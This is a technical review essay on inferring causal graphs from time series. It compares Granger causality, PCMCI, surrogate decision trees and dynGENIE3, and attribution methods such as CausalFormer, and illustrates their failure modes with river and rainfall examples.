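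Duplicate information leads to the opposite mistake. If two upstream gauges always give the same reading, removing one leaves the forecast just as good, so neither Granger-causes the town level, even though removing both may make the forecast much worse. Granger gives a similar example with two noisy measurements of an unrecorded series and concludes that neither counts as a cause when both are available. This seems wrong, because the noise in two measurements partly averages out. Each would improve the forecast a little and so count as a cause.

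Slow sampling can hide the order of events. If rain raises the river after two hours but the records are daily, cause and effect usually fall on the same day. Granger suggested that many apparently instantaneous effects in economics would disappear with more frequent data. Yuan and Shou show a case where one series Granger-causes another when researchers sample every step, but not when they sample every second step.

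Effects within a single time step cause similar problems. *Inferring causation from time series in Earth system sciences* by Runge, Bathiany and colleagues (2019) gives an example that can be adapted to a river. Rain wets the soil within the same hour and raises the upstream flow an hour later, which raises the town level within that later hour. A Granger test uses only past values, so it misses the effect of rain on soil moisture. It also wrongly gives rain a direct arrow to the town level, because the current upstream flow that carries the effect isn't among the past values. Adding current values to the forecast would reveal the link between rain and soil moisture but not its direction.

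Autocorrelation makes chance patterns look significant, because each new reading adds little to the one before. For two unrelated series whose successive values have correlations $a$ and $b$, $n$ time steps are worth only about

$$n\,\frac{1-ab}{1+ab}$$

independent observations when we test the correlation between them. With $a = b = 0.9$, a thousand hours count as about 105. Yuan and Shou simulated pairs of island populations that had no connection with each other. A popular test, which shuffles one series and checks whether the correlation gets weaker, should have reported a significant correlation in 5% of pairs. It did so in 30% to 92%, depending on how the populations changed. A test designed for autocorrelated data had a false-positive rate of 4% when the populations fluctuated around a stable level, but 21% when they drifted freely.

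### PCMCI

The correlation between the brook and the river disappears once we control for rain. Causal discovery methods based on conditional independence look for correlations that disappear in this way. In the simplest version, a researcher uses a linear formula to predict both the brook and the river from the rain, then checks whether the two sets of errors are correlated. If they aren't, the method draws no causal arrow from the brook to the river.

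A Granger test controls for the whole recorded past at once, which works badly with many series. In simulations by Runge and colleagues with 150 time steps and five lags, the test found about 80% of the true links among 5 series but only 40% among 20. With more than 30 series, there were more past values than time steps, and the test could not run. Leaving series out can also give wrong results, because an omitted series may be a common driver of those that remain.

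Their method, PCMCI, tries to control only for the values that matter. It has two stages.

1. **Choose the conditions.** For each series, start with every past value of every series as a possible parent. Remove those with no detectable dependence on the current value. Then remove those that become independent of it after controlling for the strongest remaining candidate, then for the two strongest, and so on until there is nothing left to test.
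2. **Test each link.** For each possible link, test whether cause and effect are independent after controlling for the estimated parents of both:

$$X^i_{t-\tau} \perp\!\!\!\perp X^j_t \;\big|\; \hat{\mathcal{P}}(X^j_t)\setminus\{X^i_{t-\tau}\},\; \hat{\mathcal{P}}(X^i_{t-\tau}).$$

The symbol $\perp\!\!\!\perp$ means "is independent of", and the hats mark estimates. PCMCI draws an arrow if the data reject independence.

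In the common-driver graph, the river's current level is correlated with only two past values, the rain two hours ago (0.71) and the brook one hour ago (0.50). Controlling for the rain, the stronger candidate, rules out the brook as a candidate cause. The rain remains a candidate because its correlation with the river is still 0.58 after controlling for the brook.

Controlling for the effect's parents is enough to remove common drivers and mediated effects. Controlling for the cause's parents as well accounts for autocorrelation. The cause's parents usually include its own previous value, so the test mainly uses what was new in the cause at that moment.

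Runge and colleagues tested PCMCI on 468 months of temperatures from the tropical Pacific and British Columbia. Climate scientists know that the Pacific affects Canadian temperatures on this time scale and not the reverse, yet the two series were correlated in both directions. A Granger test and PCMCI both found only the correct link, with a lag of two months. Runge and colleagues then added an artificial series that the Pacific influenced but that had no effect on Canada, and the Granger test found the true link in only 53% of simulations. With six more unrelated series, it found the link in 40%, while PCMCI still found it in more than 80%.

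In heart data from 13 pregnant women, PCMCI also recovered a known sequence in which heart rate affects diastolic blood pressure, which in turn affects systolic pressure. A measure of plain dependence connected all three. These results are encouraging, but both systems are small and researchers already knew the answers. Large real data sets with known causes are rare, so most of the evidence for PCMCI comes from simulations.

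### What PCMCI assumes

*Detecting causal associations in large nonlinear time series datasets* (Runge, Nowack and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the paper, proves that PCMCI would find the true graph with unlimited data and a suitable independence test. The proof depends on five assumptions.

| Assumption | Meaning | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Causal sufficiency | The data include every common driver | Nobody records the rain that feeds both the brook and the river |
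| Causal Markov condition | Given a variable's direct causes, the rest of the past says nothing more about it | The flow gauge is imprecise, so rain still helps to predict the town level |
| Faithfulness | Every independence in the data comes from the structure of the graph | A dam operator holds back exactly as much water as the rain adds, so rain and river level look unrelated |
| No effects within one time step | Every effect takes at least one step | Rain raises the river within hours, but the records are daily |
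| Stationarity | The relations stay the same over time | Engineers build a dam halfway through the records |

Measurement error can produce false causal links even when the data include all the right variables. Suppose the flow gauge in the chain adds an error with variance 1. The correlation between rain and the town level, controlling for the gauge's reading, is then 0.32 instead of 0, so with enough data PCMCI would draw a false direct arrow between them. In the simulations, small measurement errors did little harm, but errors as large as the system's own random variation produced too many false links.

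Other methods relax some of the assumptions. *Discovering contemporaneous and lagged causal relations in autocorrelated nonlinear time series datasets* (Runge, 2020) introduced PCMCI+, which also looks for effects within a single time step. The FCI algorithm allows for hidden common drivers and marks the arrows that such a driver might explain.

An arrow from PCMCI is therefore a hypothesis about what an intervention would do, and it depends on which series the researcher included. Runge and colleagues consider a missing arrow more reliable. An unrecorded driver can easily create a false link, but to hide a real one it would have to cancel the effect almost exactly. A missing arrow is more reliable only if the test could have detected the effect, and we can't specify in general how much data a method of this kind needs, because real effects can be arbitrarily weak.

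### Does Granger causality deserve its name?

Granger himself just called the idea "causality". According to Econlib's *Clive W. J. Granger*, economists now always add his name to distinguish it from causality based on control. For example, if the money supply Granger-causes national output, it doesn't follow that the central bank can steer the economy by changing the money supply. Granger and the economist Paul Newbold apparently also doubted the word. Mises Wire's *Depends on what the word "cause" means*, which accuses them of abusing the English language, quotes them as suggesting "temporally related" as a better term.

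A Granger test can provide information about interventions, which is the argument for keeping the word "causal". *Causal Reasoning in Graphical Time Series Models* (2012) shows that if one series doesn't Granger-cause another, intervening on the first has no effect on the second at the next step. This requires that the data include all the relevant series and that someone could carry out the intervention. The paper therefore calls Granger-causal links "potentially causal", which seems about right. *The relation between Granger causality and directed information theory* (2012) more cautiously describes Granger causality as a statistical dependence between the past of one process and the present of another.

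Researchers were still working on the question in 2025. *Re-examining Granger Causality with Causal Bayesian Networks and Reichenbachs Principles* (2025) approaches it with causal graphs and the principle that if two variables are dependent, one causes the other or they share a cause. *Learning Granger Causality under Latent Confounding via Intervention-Induced Heterogeneity* (2025) keeps a definition based on prediction, but deals with hidden common causes by using the differences that interventions create in the data. A hydrologist with only a rain gauge and a level gauge has no data from interventions, and would need knowledge of the river to rule out a hidden common cause.

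## The argument that surrogate rules miss causes in time series

Kong and colleagues don't explain why rule-based methods should have difficulty producing causal rules for time series. The argument below is therefore a reconstruction, based on what they want from an interpretation method and on the known weaknesses of surrogate trees:

1. Temporal causal discovery should produce a graph of arrows with lags and strengths, but a tree produces combinations of conditions for a single output.
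2. A tree-growing algorithm chooses the tests that best reproduce the network's output, so it may choose a lag that only varies with the one the network uses.
3. A tree that copies the network perfectly also copies its mistakes about causes.
4. A test against a threshold doesn't say how large an effect is.

The closest published version of this argument may be a remark by Lim and Zohren (2020) in *Time Series Forecasting With Deep Learning*. They write that methods for explaining a trained network typically ignore the sequential dependencies between its inputs, which makes the methods hard to apply to complex time series. But their criticism also covers the kind of method that Kong and colleagues prefer, since one of their examples is SHAP, which gives each input an attribution score.

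### From rules to a graph

A tree explains one output, but a researcher can fit one tree per series. With $N$ series and lags from 1 to $K$, each tree receives $NK$ past values and learns to reproduce the network's forecast of one series. If the tree for series $j$ tests series $i$ at lag $k$, the researcher draws an arrow from $i$ to $j$ and labels it $k$. For the rain and river data in the first section, the test "rain two hours ago above 5 mm?" becomes an arrow from rain to river level with a lag of two hours.

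This also works for rules that combine conditions. Suppose a tree predicts high water only if it rained two hours ago and the ground was wet one hour ago. Each condition becomes an arrow, but the graph no longer shows that both are necessary.

Huynh-Thu and Geurts (2018), in *dynGENIE3*, use a similar method to find out which genes regulate which others. They fit their trees to measurements of gene activity, not to a network's outputs, and grow a forest of 1,000 trees for each gene. The forest for gene $j$ learns the function $f_j$ in

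$$f_j(\mathbf{x}(t))=\alpha_j\,x_j(t)+\frac{x_j(t+\Delta)-x_j(t)}{\Delta},$$

where $x_j$ is the activity of gene $j$, $\alpha_j$ is the rate at which that activity decays by itself, $\mathbf{x}(t)$ holds the activities of all the genes at time $t$, and $\Delta$ is the time until the next measurement. The right side is the speed at which gene $j$ changed between two measurements, with the natural decay added back.

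The strength of each arrow comes from the splits. If a test divides a group $S$ of $n$ examples into groups $S_L$ and $S_R$ of sizes $n_L$ and $n_R$, the gene in the test is credited with

$$n\,\mathrm{Var}(S)-n_L\,\mathrm{Var}(S_L)-n_R\,\mathrm{Var}(S_R),$$

which is the amount of variation in the output that the test removes. Adding up a gene's credit within each tree, averaging over the forest and dividing by the total for all the other genes gives a strength between 0 and 1.

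Huynh-Thu and Geurts tested the method on simulated networks from DREAM4, a public competition in which the true links are known. The table shows some of their results for time series with 21 measurements each. The score is the average of $-\log_{10} p$, where $p$ is the probability that a random ranking of the possible links would do at least as well.

| Method | Networks of 10 genes | Networks of 100 genes |
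|---|---|---|
| CSI, a Bayesian method | 4.7 | 57.5 |
| dynGENIE3 | 4.4 | 47.6 |
| GENIE3, the same idea without the order of measurements | 1.9 | 13.6 |
| Granger causality | 2.8 | 7.7 |
| Random ranking | 0.3 | 0.6 |

dynGENIE3 came second of the 13 methods at both sizes. CSI did better but was far slower. It could take more than 48 hours for each gene in the larger networks, while dynGENIE3 needed only minutes for a whole network. On real data from yeast, fruit flies and the bacterium *E. coli*, dynGENIE3 was one of only three methods that found significantly more known links than chance in all three species. It remains in use, for example in *Data driven network inference and longitudinal transcriptomics unveil dynamic regulation*, which applies it to models of leukaemia.

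Trees can therefore produce a causal graph from time series that is good by the standards of the field. But dynGENIE3's rules aren't readable, because it uses 1,000 trees per gene. It also ranks the possible links without giving a cutoff between real and false ones, and it doesn't estimate lags, because every forecast covers a single interval between measurements.

Other methods do handle lags. *Time-resolved oxidative signal convergence across the algae–embryophyte divide* uses SWING, which combines random forests with Granger causality and lets the user set a minimum and a maximum lag. Gallo, Carballido and Ponzoni (2011), in *Discovering time-lagged rules from microarray data using gene profile classifiers*, infer rules between genes with delays of any length. Furqan and Siyal (2016), in *Inference of biological networks using Bi-directional Random Forest Granger causality*, apply forests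 to brain scans as well as genes. Because all of these methods learn from data rather than from a network's forecasts, they show that trees can produce a graph with lags, but not that a tree fitted to those forecasts would produce the right one.

### Lags that stand in for each other

Suppose an upstream pump is either on or off, and each hour it stays in the same state with probability 0.98. A network predicts a high river whenever the pump was on three hours earlier, and uses no other input. If a surrogate tree tests the pump's state at a different lag, it agrees with the network whenever the pump was in the same state at both times. For two times that are $d$ hours apart, the probability of this is

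$$\frac{1+0.96^d}{2},$$

where 0.96 is the correlation between successive hours.

| Lag in the tree's test | Fidelity on real histories | Fidelity if each hour is an independent coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours (the one the network uses) | 100% | 100% |
| 2 hours | 98% | 50% |
| 1 hour | 96% | 50% |
| Current hour | 94% | 50% |

A tree whose inputs go back only two hours has a fidelity of 98%, and one that uses only the current hour still has 94%. Either figure would normally count as good, but both trees give the wrong delay.

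If the window includes the pump's state three hours ago and there are plenty of examples, CART will choose the correct test, because no other test separates the network's outputs perfectly. It can't if the window is too short, but methods that don't use trees have the same problem. In *TCD-Arena* (2026), Stein, Penzel and colleagues tested ten causal discovery methods on simulated series with true lags of up to three or four steps. The nine methods that needed a maximum lag all did much worse when they could search only one or two steps back. The error, which is 0 for a perfect graph, rose from 0.42 to 0.78 for an ordinary vector autoregression and from 0.60 to 0.87 for PCMCI. Searching five or six steps back did much less harm, with errors of 0.47 and 0.68 respectively.

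A long window doesn't help if too few examples reach a node. Suppose 30 windows from widely separated times reach a node deep in the tree. The probability that the pump's states two and three hours earlier match in all 30 is $0.98^{30}$, or about 55%. If they all match, tests on the two states have the same gain, so the choice between them is arbitrary.

A network may also combine several lags. Suppose it uses the pump's state two, three and four hours ago, and predicts a high river if the pump was on at least two of those times. A tree that tests only the state three hours ago disagrees with the network only if that state differs from the other two. The probability of this is $0.02^2$, so the tree's fidelity is 99.96%, even though it leaves out two of the three lags the network uses.

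Huynh-Thu and Geurts found a similar conflict between prediction and causes in real data. They varied the decay rates $\alpha_j$ and compared how well the forests predicted gene activity with how many known links they found. Better predictions went with more known links for yeast, but with fewer for fruit flies and *E. coli*. This evidence is uncertain because the lists of known links are incomplete, but it suggests that choosing the model with the best predictions can be the wrong way to look for causes.

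### Varying the lags independently

A surrogate's inputs don't have to come from real records, so a researcher can generate inputs in which the lags are uncorrelated. If an independent coin toss sets each hour's pump state, the two-hour rule agrees with the network only half the time, as the last column of the table shows. For the network that combines three lags, the fidelity of the single test falls from 99.96% to 75%. Given enough of these inputs, a tree-growing algorithm would find the right lags in both cases.

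Many of these histories are unrealistic, a drawback they share with TREPAN's artificial inputs. A window of four hourly states, from the current hour to three hours ago, has 16 possible histories. The two in which the pump switches every hour make up 12.5% of the random inputs but occur in only about one in 125,000 real windows. If the training data included no such history, the network's outputs for it may be arbitrary.

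Researchers have had the same dispute about attribution. A Shapley value scores an input by how much the output changes when that input becomes known, averaged over all the orders in which the inputs could become known. To calculate it, a researcher must decide what to assume about the unknown inputs. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Janzing and colleagues recommend varying them independently for almost all purposes, while Aas and colleagues object that this evaluates the model at points that never occur.

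Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that whether to vary features independently or respect their correlations depends on the question. They trained a linear model to predict whether a person would die within five years, using age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index wasn't an input, so it received no credit when they varied the features independently, but it did when they respected the correlations, because it varies with the features the model used. Varying features independently gives better scores for a rejected loan applicant who wants to know what to change. In their tests on loan data, changing the features ranked highest by this method reduced the model's estimate of the risk much more than changing those ranked highest by the other.

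However, the scores that accounted for correlations were better at finding causes. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then trained a linear model of a kind that tends to use one gene from each correlated group and ignore the rest. The scores that accounted for correlations also gave credit to the ignored genes, so they recovered more of the 40 true causes. Independent inputs are therefore the right way to learn which lags the network uses, but an accurate explanation of the network will omit any cause the network doesn't use.

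Attribution doesn't solve the underlying problem either. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when the features are collinear, meaning they nearly duplicate each other. When the effects of two such features differed by only 0.10, their order was highly unstable with both ordinary SHAP values and a version that varies features independently.

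A compromise is to change one value in a real history and leave the rest unchanged. Redden, Wang and Li (2026) do this with a trained forecasting network in *Causal-INSIGHT*. They set one series at one time step to an extreme but plausible value, usually its recorded maximum, and look for the delay at which each forecast changes most. They applied this to Kong and colleagues' network and compared the delays with those from the original interpretation method. Across 50 data sets with known delays, the share of correct delays rose by a median of 0.30.

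A researcher could fit a tree to altered histories like these, which would be more realistic than coin tosses. But changing one hour at a time can miss combinations. If the pump has been off all day, switching one hour to "on" never changes the forecast of the network that needs two "on" hours out of three. Redden and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit, since they change only one series at a time and may miss effects that require changing several.

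### A perfect copy of a misleading forecast

Even a tree that uses the same inputs as the network can get the causes wrong. In the common-driver graph from the previous section, rain affects a brook after one hour and a river after two, and the brook has no effect on the river. Suppose it rains in half of all hours, at random. The brook matches the rain 95% of the time, so it is high after 95% of wet hours and 5% of dry ones. The river matches the rain 90% of the time. The rain gauge is wrong in 10% of hours.

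A network that forecasts the river can use the gauge reading from two hours ago and the state of the brook one hour ago. When the two disagree about whether it rained, the brook is more likely to be right, because it is wrong 5% of the time and the gauge 10%. The best yes-or-no forecast therefore always follows the brook. It is correct when the brook and the river both match the rain or both fail to match it, which has a probability of

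$$0.95\times 0.90+0.05\times 0.10=0.86.$$

The surrogate tree has only one test, which predicts a high river if the brook was high an hour ago. This rule has 100% fidelity to the network across all possible inputs and is right 86% of the time. But if engineers pumped water into the brook to keep it high, the river would be high only half the time. A better algorithm for fitting the tree wouldn't help, because the tree already describes the network perfectly. Training the network more wouldn't help either, because no yes-or-no forecast from these records can be right more than 86% of the time.

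Fitting the tree to the network's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no predictions would help a little. The table assumes the network gives the best possible probabilities. In the middle columns, the other input indicates that it rained.

| Change | Yes-or-no forecast | Forecast probability of a high river | Real probability after an intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brook one hour ago, from low to high | no → yes | 0.36 → 0.90 | 0.50 → 0.50 |
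| Rain two hours ago, from dry to wet | yes → yes | 0.64 → 0.90 | 0.10 → 0.90 |

The rain now affects the forecast, so a tree fitted to the probabilities would include it. But the false arrow from the brook remains, and it looks about twice as strong as the true one.

Measurement error can even reverse the apparent direction of an effect. Nalatore, Rangarajan and Ding (2007), in *Mitigating the effects of measurement noise on Granger causality*, simulated two series in which $Y$ affects $X$ one step later and $X$ has no effect on $Y$. They then added measurement error to both, with most of it in $Y$, where the error was slightly larger than the series' own variation. A Granger analysis of the noisy data found an effect of $X$ on $Y$ but none of $Y$ on $X$. They showed mathematically that in a system like this, only measurement error in the cause can create a false effect, while error in either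 series can hide the true one. Their algorithm reduced the problem by estimating and removing the error, but it relies on a model of how the error arises.

Noise, like a hidden common cause, can also create false links between series that don't affect each other. *Validity of time reversal for testing Granger causality* (2015) found false links from both sources when it applied standard Granger tests to simulated pairs of series. *The Sensitivity of Trivariate Granger Causality to Test Criteria and Data Errors* (2019) examines how noise leads to false and missed links among three series.

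People's reactions to a series can also mislead a network. Lim and Zohren describe a circular problem in which an action affects the target, but people choose the action in response to the target. If operators open a sluice gate whenever the river starts to rise, the records will show high water after the gate opens, even if opening it lowers the river. A network may learn the rule "if the gate is open, predict high water", and a faithful tree would then contain it.

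### Why this isn't a problem with rules

None of these mistakes comes from the tree. If a network's yes-or-no forecast depends on the brook, any faithful account will attribute the forecast to the brook, whether the account consists of rules, attribution scores or the network's own weights. The method Kong and colleagues propose also interprets a trained forecaster, so the same objection applies. Redden and colleagues call their graphs "model-implied" for this reason. They say that without further assumptions, such as no hidden common causes, the graphs don't necessarily show the causes behind the data.

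Methods that analyse the data directly avoid mistakes that a network makes in training, such as relying on a coincidence, but they still depend on the quality of the data. *CausalCompass* (Yi, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compares 11 methods of causal discovery for time series and lists none as designed for measurement error or hidden common causes. Results generally got worse as these problems became more severe. Methods based on neural networks usually still did best, so the possibility of inheriting a network's mistakes isn't a good reason to avoid networks altogether.

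Interventions provide the information that passive records lack. In the DREAM4 competition, some of the data came from knockouts, experiments that switch off one gene at a time. For networks of 100 genes, dynGENIE3 scored 47.6 with time series alone and 73.5 when Huynh-Thu and Geurts added steady-state measurements. Combining its ranking with a simple score from the knockouts raised the result to 132.8. The knockout score alone reached 99.0, and the competition's winner reached 103.1. For a river, the equivalent would be to open the gate at random times and record what happens.

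### Thresholds and the size of an effect

The rule "if rain two hours ago was above 5 mm, predict a level above 1.4 m" doesn't show how much the river rises. A tree can give a partial answer if its leaves contain average levels instead of yes-or-no labels. In the rain and river table, from hour 3 onwards, the level averages 1.55 m in the two hours that had heavy rain two hours earlier and 1.15 m in the other four, so the leaves differ by 0.40 m.

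This figure describes the step across the threshold, not the effect of each millimetre of rain. The river reached 1.6 m after 12 mm of rain and 1.5 m after 8 mm, but the tree predicts 1.55 m for both. More splits would give smaller steps. A tree with a linear formula in each leaf, such as SLIM, could give a slope within each range.

The difference between two leaves may also include the effects of other variables that differ between them. In the brook example, the river is high 86% of the time in one leaf and 14% in the other, a difference of 72 percentage points, although the brook's true effect is zero. Attribution scores can be just as misleading here because they also measure effects on a forecast.

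Kong and colleagues can't object strongly to missing effect sizes, because the arrows in their final graph have lags but no strengths. They use scores only to decide which arrows to draw. For each series, they group the possible causes by score and keep the top groups. dynGENIE3 scores each gene based on the splits that use it, and those scores could be used in the same way. The argument about thresholds is therefore weak against surrogate trees in particular.

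### Three sources of failure

When a surrogate tree gives the wrong cause or the wrong delay, the error may come from what its rules can express, from how the tree was fitted, or from the network and its data. Each source of error needs a different test and remedy.

| Source of failure | Example | How to detect it | What might help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule language | The network uses the change in river level, but each test compares one value with a threshold | A small tree fits badly, but fits well after the researcher adds differences or longer lags | Better inputs or richer tests |
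| Fitting | The tree tests the pump two hours ago, but the network uses its state three hours ago | Changing one input affects the tree and the network differently | More varied inputs to the network |
| Network and data | The network follows the brook because the rain gauge is unreliable | The tree and the network respond alike to every change, but the real river responds differently | Better measurements, or interventions |

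Fidelity on ordinary records is most useful for detecting problems with the language, such as a tree that needs hundreds of leaves to express a comparison. It is much less useful for detecting the other two kinds of problem. The tree with the wrong pump delay had 98% fidelity, and the tree that followed the brook had 100%.

A tree can also have several of these faults at once. If its window stops at two hours, it can't express a three-hour delay, but its fidelity will still be high if the series is strongly autocorrelated, so the omission is hard to notice. A researcher who then lengthens the window may find the lag that the network uses and still miss the real cause, because the network relied on a consequence of it.

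### Which version of the claim survives

Rule-based methods can be applied to temporal causal discovery, so the strongest form of the claim, that they are "not applicable", is wrong. Rules can express lags, a set of trees can be turned into a graph, and dynGENIE3 and similar methods have recovered many known links from time series.

The argument holds only in a narrower form. If a researcher fits a small tree to a network's forecasts on ordinary records and checks only its fidelity to those forecasts, the tree's tests are not reliable evidence of which series and lags the network uses. This is a problem for time series because neighbouring values are so similar. It comes mainly from how the inputs are chosen and how the tree is checked, so a researcher can reduce it by changing the network's inputs and comparing the responses.

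A surrogate tree can't establish what an intervention would do in the world, but no other explanation of the same network can either without further assumptions about the data. This limitation is therefore no reason to prefer attribution methods over rules.

Kong and colleagues' choice of attribution would be justified if it recovered causes and delays better than surrogate trees do, but they don't make that comparison. The two large comparisons by Stein and colleagues and Yi and colleagues don't include a rule-based method either. Among the arrows that Kong and colleagues' method identified correctly, the average share with the right lag ranged from 42% to 74% across five kinds of data, so another method could do better on delays. A direct test would use one trained forecaster on data with known causes, fit a tree to its forecasts for each series, and compare the tree's arrows and lags with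 those from attribution.

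## Reading a causal graph from a forecasting network

Like surrogate trees, attribution methods start with a network that forecasts several series. But they look for causes in the network's weights, or in how its forecasts depend on each input, without fitting a second model.

### Causes in the weights

*Neural Granger Causality for Nonlinear Time Series* (Tank, Shojaie and colleagues, 2018) uses a separate network to forecast each series. In a shared network, several forecasts would depend on the same hidden units, so a large weight on an input such as rain wouldn't show which forecast depends on it.

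Their cMLP is a feedforward network with a window of $K$ past steps. Its first hidden layer computes

$$h_t=\sigma\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{K}W^{k}x_{t-k}+b\Big),$$

where column $j$ of $W^k$ holds the weights on series $j$ at lag $k$. If that column is zero at every lag, series $j$ can't affect the forecast, and the graph gets no arrow from it. To produce such zeros, training minimises the forecasting error plus the penalty

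$$\lambda\sum_{j}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big\lVert (W^{k}_{:j},\dots,W^{K}_{:j})\big\rVert .$$

For each series, the weights at the longest lag appear in all $K$ terms of the penalty and the weights at lag one appear in only one, so the penalty is heaviest on the weights for older values. Training keeps a series' weights up to some lag and sets those at longer lags to zero. This gives only the maximum delay. If rain takes three hours to affect a river, the network also keeps the weights for one and two hours.

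The companion method, cLSTM, uses a recurrent network and puts a similar penalty on its input weights. It doesn't need a fixed window, but its input weights aren't specific to any lag, so the arrows in its causal graph don't show delays.

Tank and colleagues tested cMLP and cLSTM on Lorenz-96, a simplified climate model in which each variable depends on itself and three neighbours. They scored them by AUC, the probability that a true arrow ranks above a false one. With 1,000 time steps, cMLP reached 0.99 and cLSTM 0.90 on a mildly chaotic version of the model. On a more chaotic version, cMLP reached 0.92 and cLSTM 0.96.

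If a series has a column of zero weights, the network doesn't use that series. The network may also ignore a series with a nonzero column, because the effects of several weights can cancel in later layers, although the penalty makes this unlikely. The number of arrows in the graph depends on the researcher's choice of $\lambda$. Some related methods need a cutoff below which a weight counts as zero. *Exploring Neural Granger Causality with xLSTMs* (2025) treats this as a disadvantage and avoids it by training for exact zeros.

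TCDF, a 2019 method by Nauta, Bucur and Seifert, uses convolutional networks with attention. The attention weights, which control how much each series contributes, indicate the causes, and the convolution weights indicate the delays.

Kong and colleagues object that all these methods read only part of the network. Later layers may amplify or cancel whatever an attention weight lets through. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (Wang, Wang and Huang, 2026) provides evidence for this. Raw attention gave fairly accurate graphs in one-layer transformers but revealed little about the causes in deep ones.

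### How CausalFormer draws an arrow

CausalFormer, Kong and colleagues' own method, tries to account for the later layers as well. It works as follows:

1. For every pair of series, the network learns a kernel, a list of weights with one for each step in the window. It uses the kernel to form a weighted sum of one series' values for forecasting the other.
2. An attention matrix mixes these sums, and two further layers turn the mixture into forecasts. Training penalises large kernel weights and a large attention mask.
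3. To find the causes of one series, the method gives its forecast a relevance of 1 and passes this relevance backwards, layer by layer, to the attention matrix and the kernels.
4. It multiplies each relevance by the size of the corresponding gradient and sets negative results to zero.
5. It clusters the attention scores into $n$ groups and draws an arrow from every series in the top $m$ groups.
6. The largest kernel score for an arrow gives its lag.

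In a layer with inputs $x_i$, weights $W_{ij}$ and constants $b_j$, relevance passes backwards according to

$$R_i=\sum_j \frac{x_i W_{ij}}{\sum_{i'}x_{i'}W_{i'j}+b_j}\,R_j .$$

Suppose a unit's output is 10, of which rain contributes 6, the river level 3 and the constant 1. If the unit has a relevance of 1, rain receives 0.6 and the river level 0.3. The constant's share of 0.1 is discarded, so no series is assigned relevance for a part of the forecast that doesn't depend on the data.

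Step 4 can change the ranking. An attention weight with relevance 0.5 and gradient 2 scores 1.0, which is lower than the 1.2 for a weight with relevance 0.4 and gradient 3. Step 4 can also remove a real cause. If rain adds 6 to a unit's output and an open sluice gate subtracts 2, their relevances are 1.5 and −0.5. Unless other layers reverse the sign, the gate scores zero, even though opening it lowers the river.

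One of the clusters always ranks highest, so every series normally receives at least one arrow, possibly from itself, even if none of the recorded series affects it. Each arrow also has only one lag, so the graph can't show that rain acts after both two and five hours.

### Results and missing delays

Kong and colleagues tested CausalFormer on four small artificial graphs, Lorenz-96, and a collection of fMRI brain-scan series. The F1 score combines the share of drawn arrows that are real with the share of real arrows the method finds. The last three columns show the share of delays that are correct.

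| Data | F1, cMLP | F1, cLSTM | F1, TCDF | F1, CausalFormer | Delays, cMLP | Delays, TCDF | Delays, CausalFormer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Mediator | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.63 |
| V-structure | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| Fork | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.46 |
| Lorenz-96 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
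| fMRI | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.66 | – | – | – |

CausalFormer had the best F1 score, or tied for it, on every data set, but its leads were small. On fMRI, a method called CUTS came second with 0.61, and the scores of both methods had standard deviations of about 0.1. The comparison may also favour CausalFormer, because Kong and colleagues tuned its settings for each data set but ran the other methods with their authors' settings. In two cases, they chose CausalFormer's settings using their knowledge that the true graph had few arrows between different series.

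A graph with every possible arrow is a useful baseline for Lorenz-96. Each of the ten series depends on four series, including itself, so this graph has a precision of 0.4, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of 0.57. CausalFormer's F1 score of 0.69 is only a little higher, and TCDF's 0.46 is lower.

Kong and colleagues call the fMRI data real, but *CausalRivers* (Stein, Shadaydeh and colleagues, 2025) lists the same collection as synthetic. If the data are synthetic, all of CausalFormer's F1 scores come from artificial data. On real North Atlantic sea temperatures, CausalFormer's arrows generally followed the known ocean currents, but there was no true graph to score them against.

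In the most informative experiment, the researchers removed parts of the method and tested it on the fMRI data. F1 fell from 0.66 to 0.44 when they used the attention and kernel weights directly as scores, to 0.50 with gradients alone, and to 0.54 with relevance alone. On this data, how the causal graph is read from a network therefore matters at least as much as which network in the table is used.

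CausalFormer did worst on delays. On the fork data, where one series drives two others, it gave the right delay for 46% of arrows, compared with 100% for TCDF. Kong and colleagues explain that cMLP penalises older values and TCDF has a convolution suited to delays, while their network treats the whole window equally. Redden and colleagues recovered many more correct delays from CausalFormer by changing its inputs and watching the forecasts, so the network itself may not be the main problem.

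On one of the brain networks, CausalFormer missed one arrow and drew two indirect effects as direct ones. cMLP, TCDF and CUTS each drew at least one arrow backwards, which is usually a worse mistake for someone planning an intervention. *One Thing Leads to Another* (Butler, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) describes a measure that reflects this difference. The structural intervention distance counts the pairs of variables for which a graph implies the wrong effect of an intervention. In the chain from rain to upstream flow to town level, an extra arrow from rain to town level adds nothing to the distance, because the graph still gives the right estimate for every intervention. Reversing the arrow between upstream flow and town level leads to wrong estimates.

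### When gradients identify causes

Wang and colleagues give a theoretical argument for attribution. They prove that, under certain assumptions, series $j$ affects series $i$ at lag $\ell$ if and only if

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{j,t-\ell}}\log p(X_{i,t}\mid X_{<t})\right)^{2}\right]>0 .$$

In words, a slight change in that past value must sometimes change the forecast distribution of $X_i$. This condition covers changes in the forecast's spread, which the usual Granger test ignores, as well as changes in its average.

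The proof requires that no hidden variable creates a false dependence, that every effect takes at least one step, that the window contains all the true lags and that effects don't cancel exactly. An unreliable rain gauge can violate the first condition, because the true rainfall is then a hidden common driver of the brook and the river. CausalFormer doesn't meet the second condition, because its forecasts can use the current values of other series. If rain wets the soil within the hour, the soil's moisture in that hour also helps to predict the rain, and the arrow may wrongly point from soil moisture to rain.

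Under the theorem, the correct forecast distribution determines the graph, so any method that correctly identifies which inputs this distribution depends on would find the same arrows. The method doesn't have to involve a transformer or attribution, and a set of trees could work in principle.

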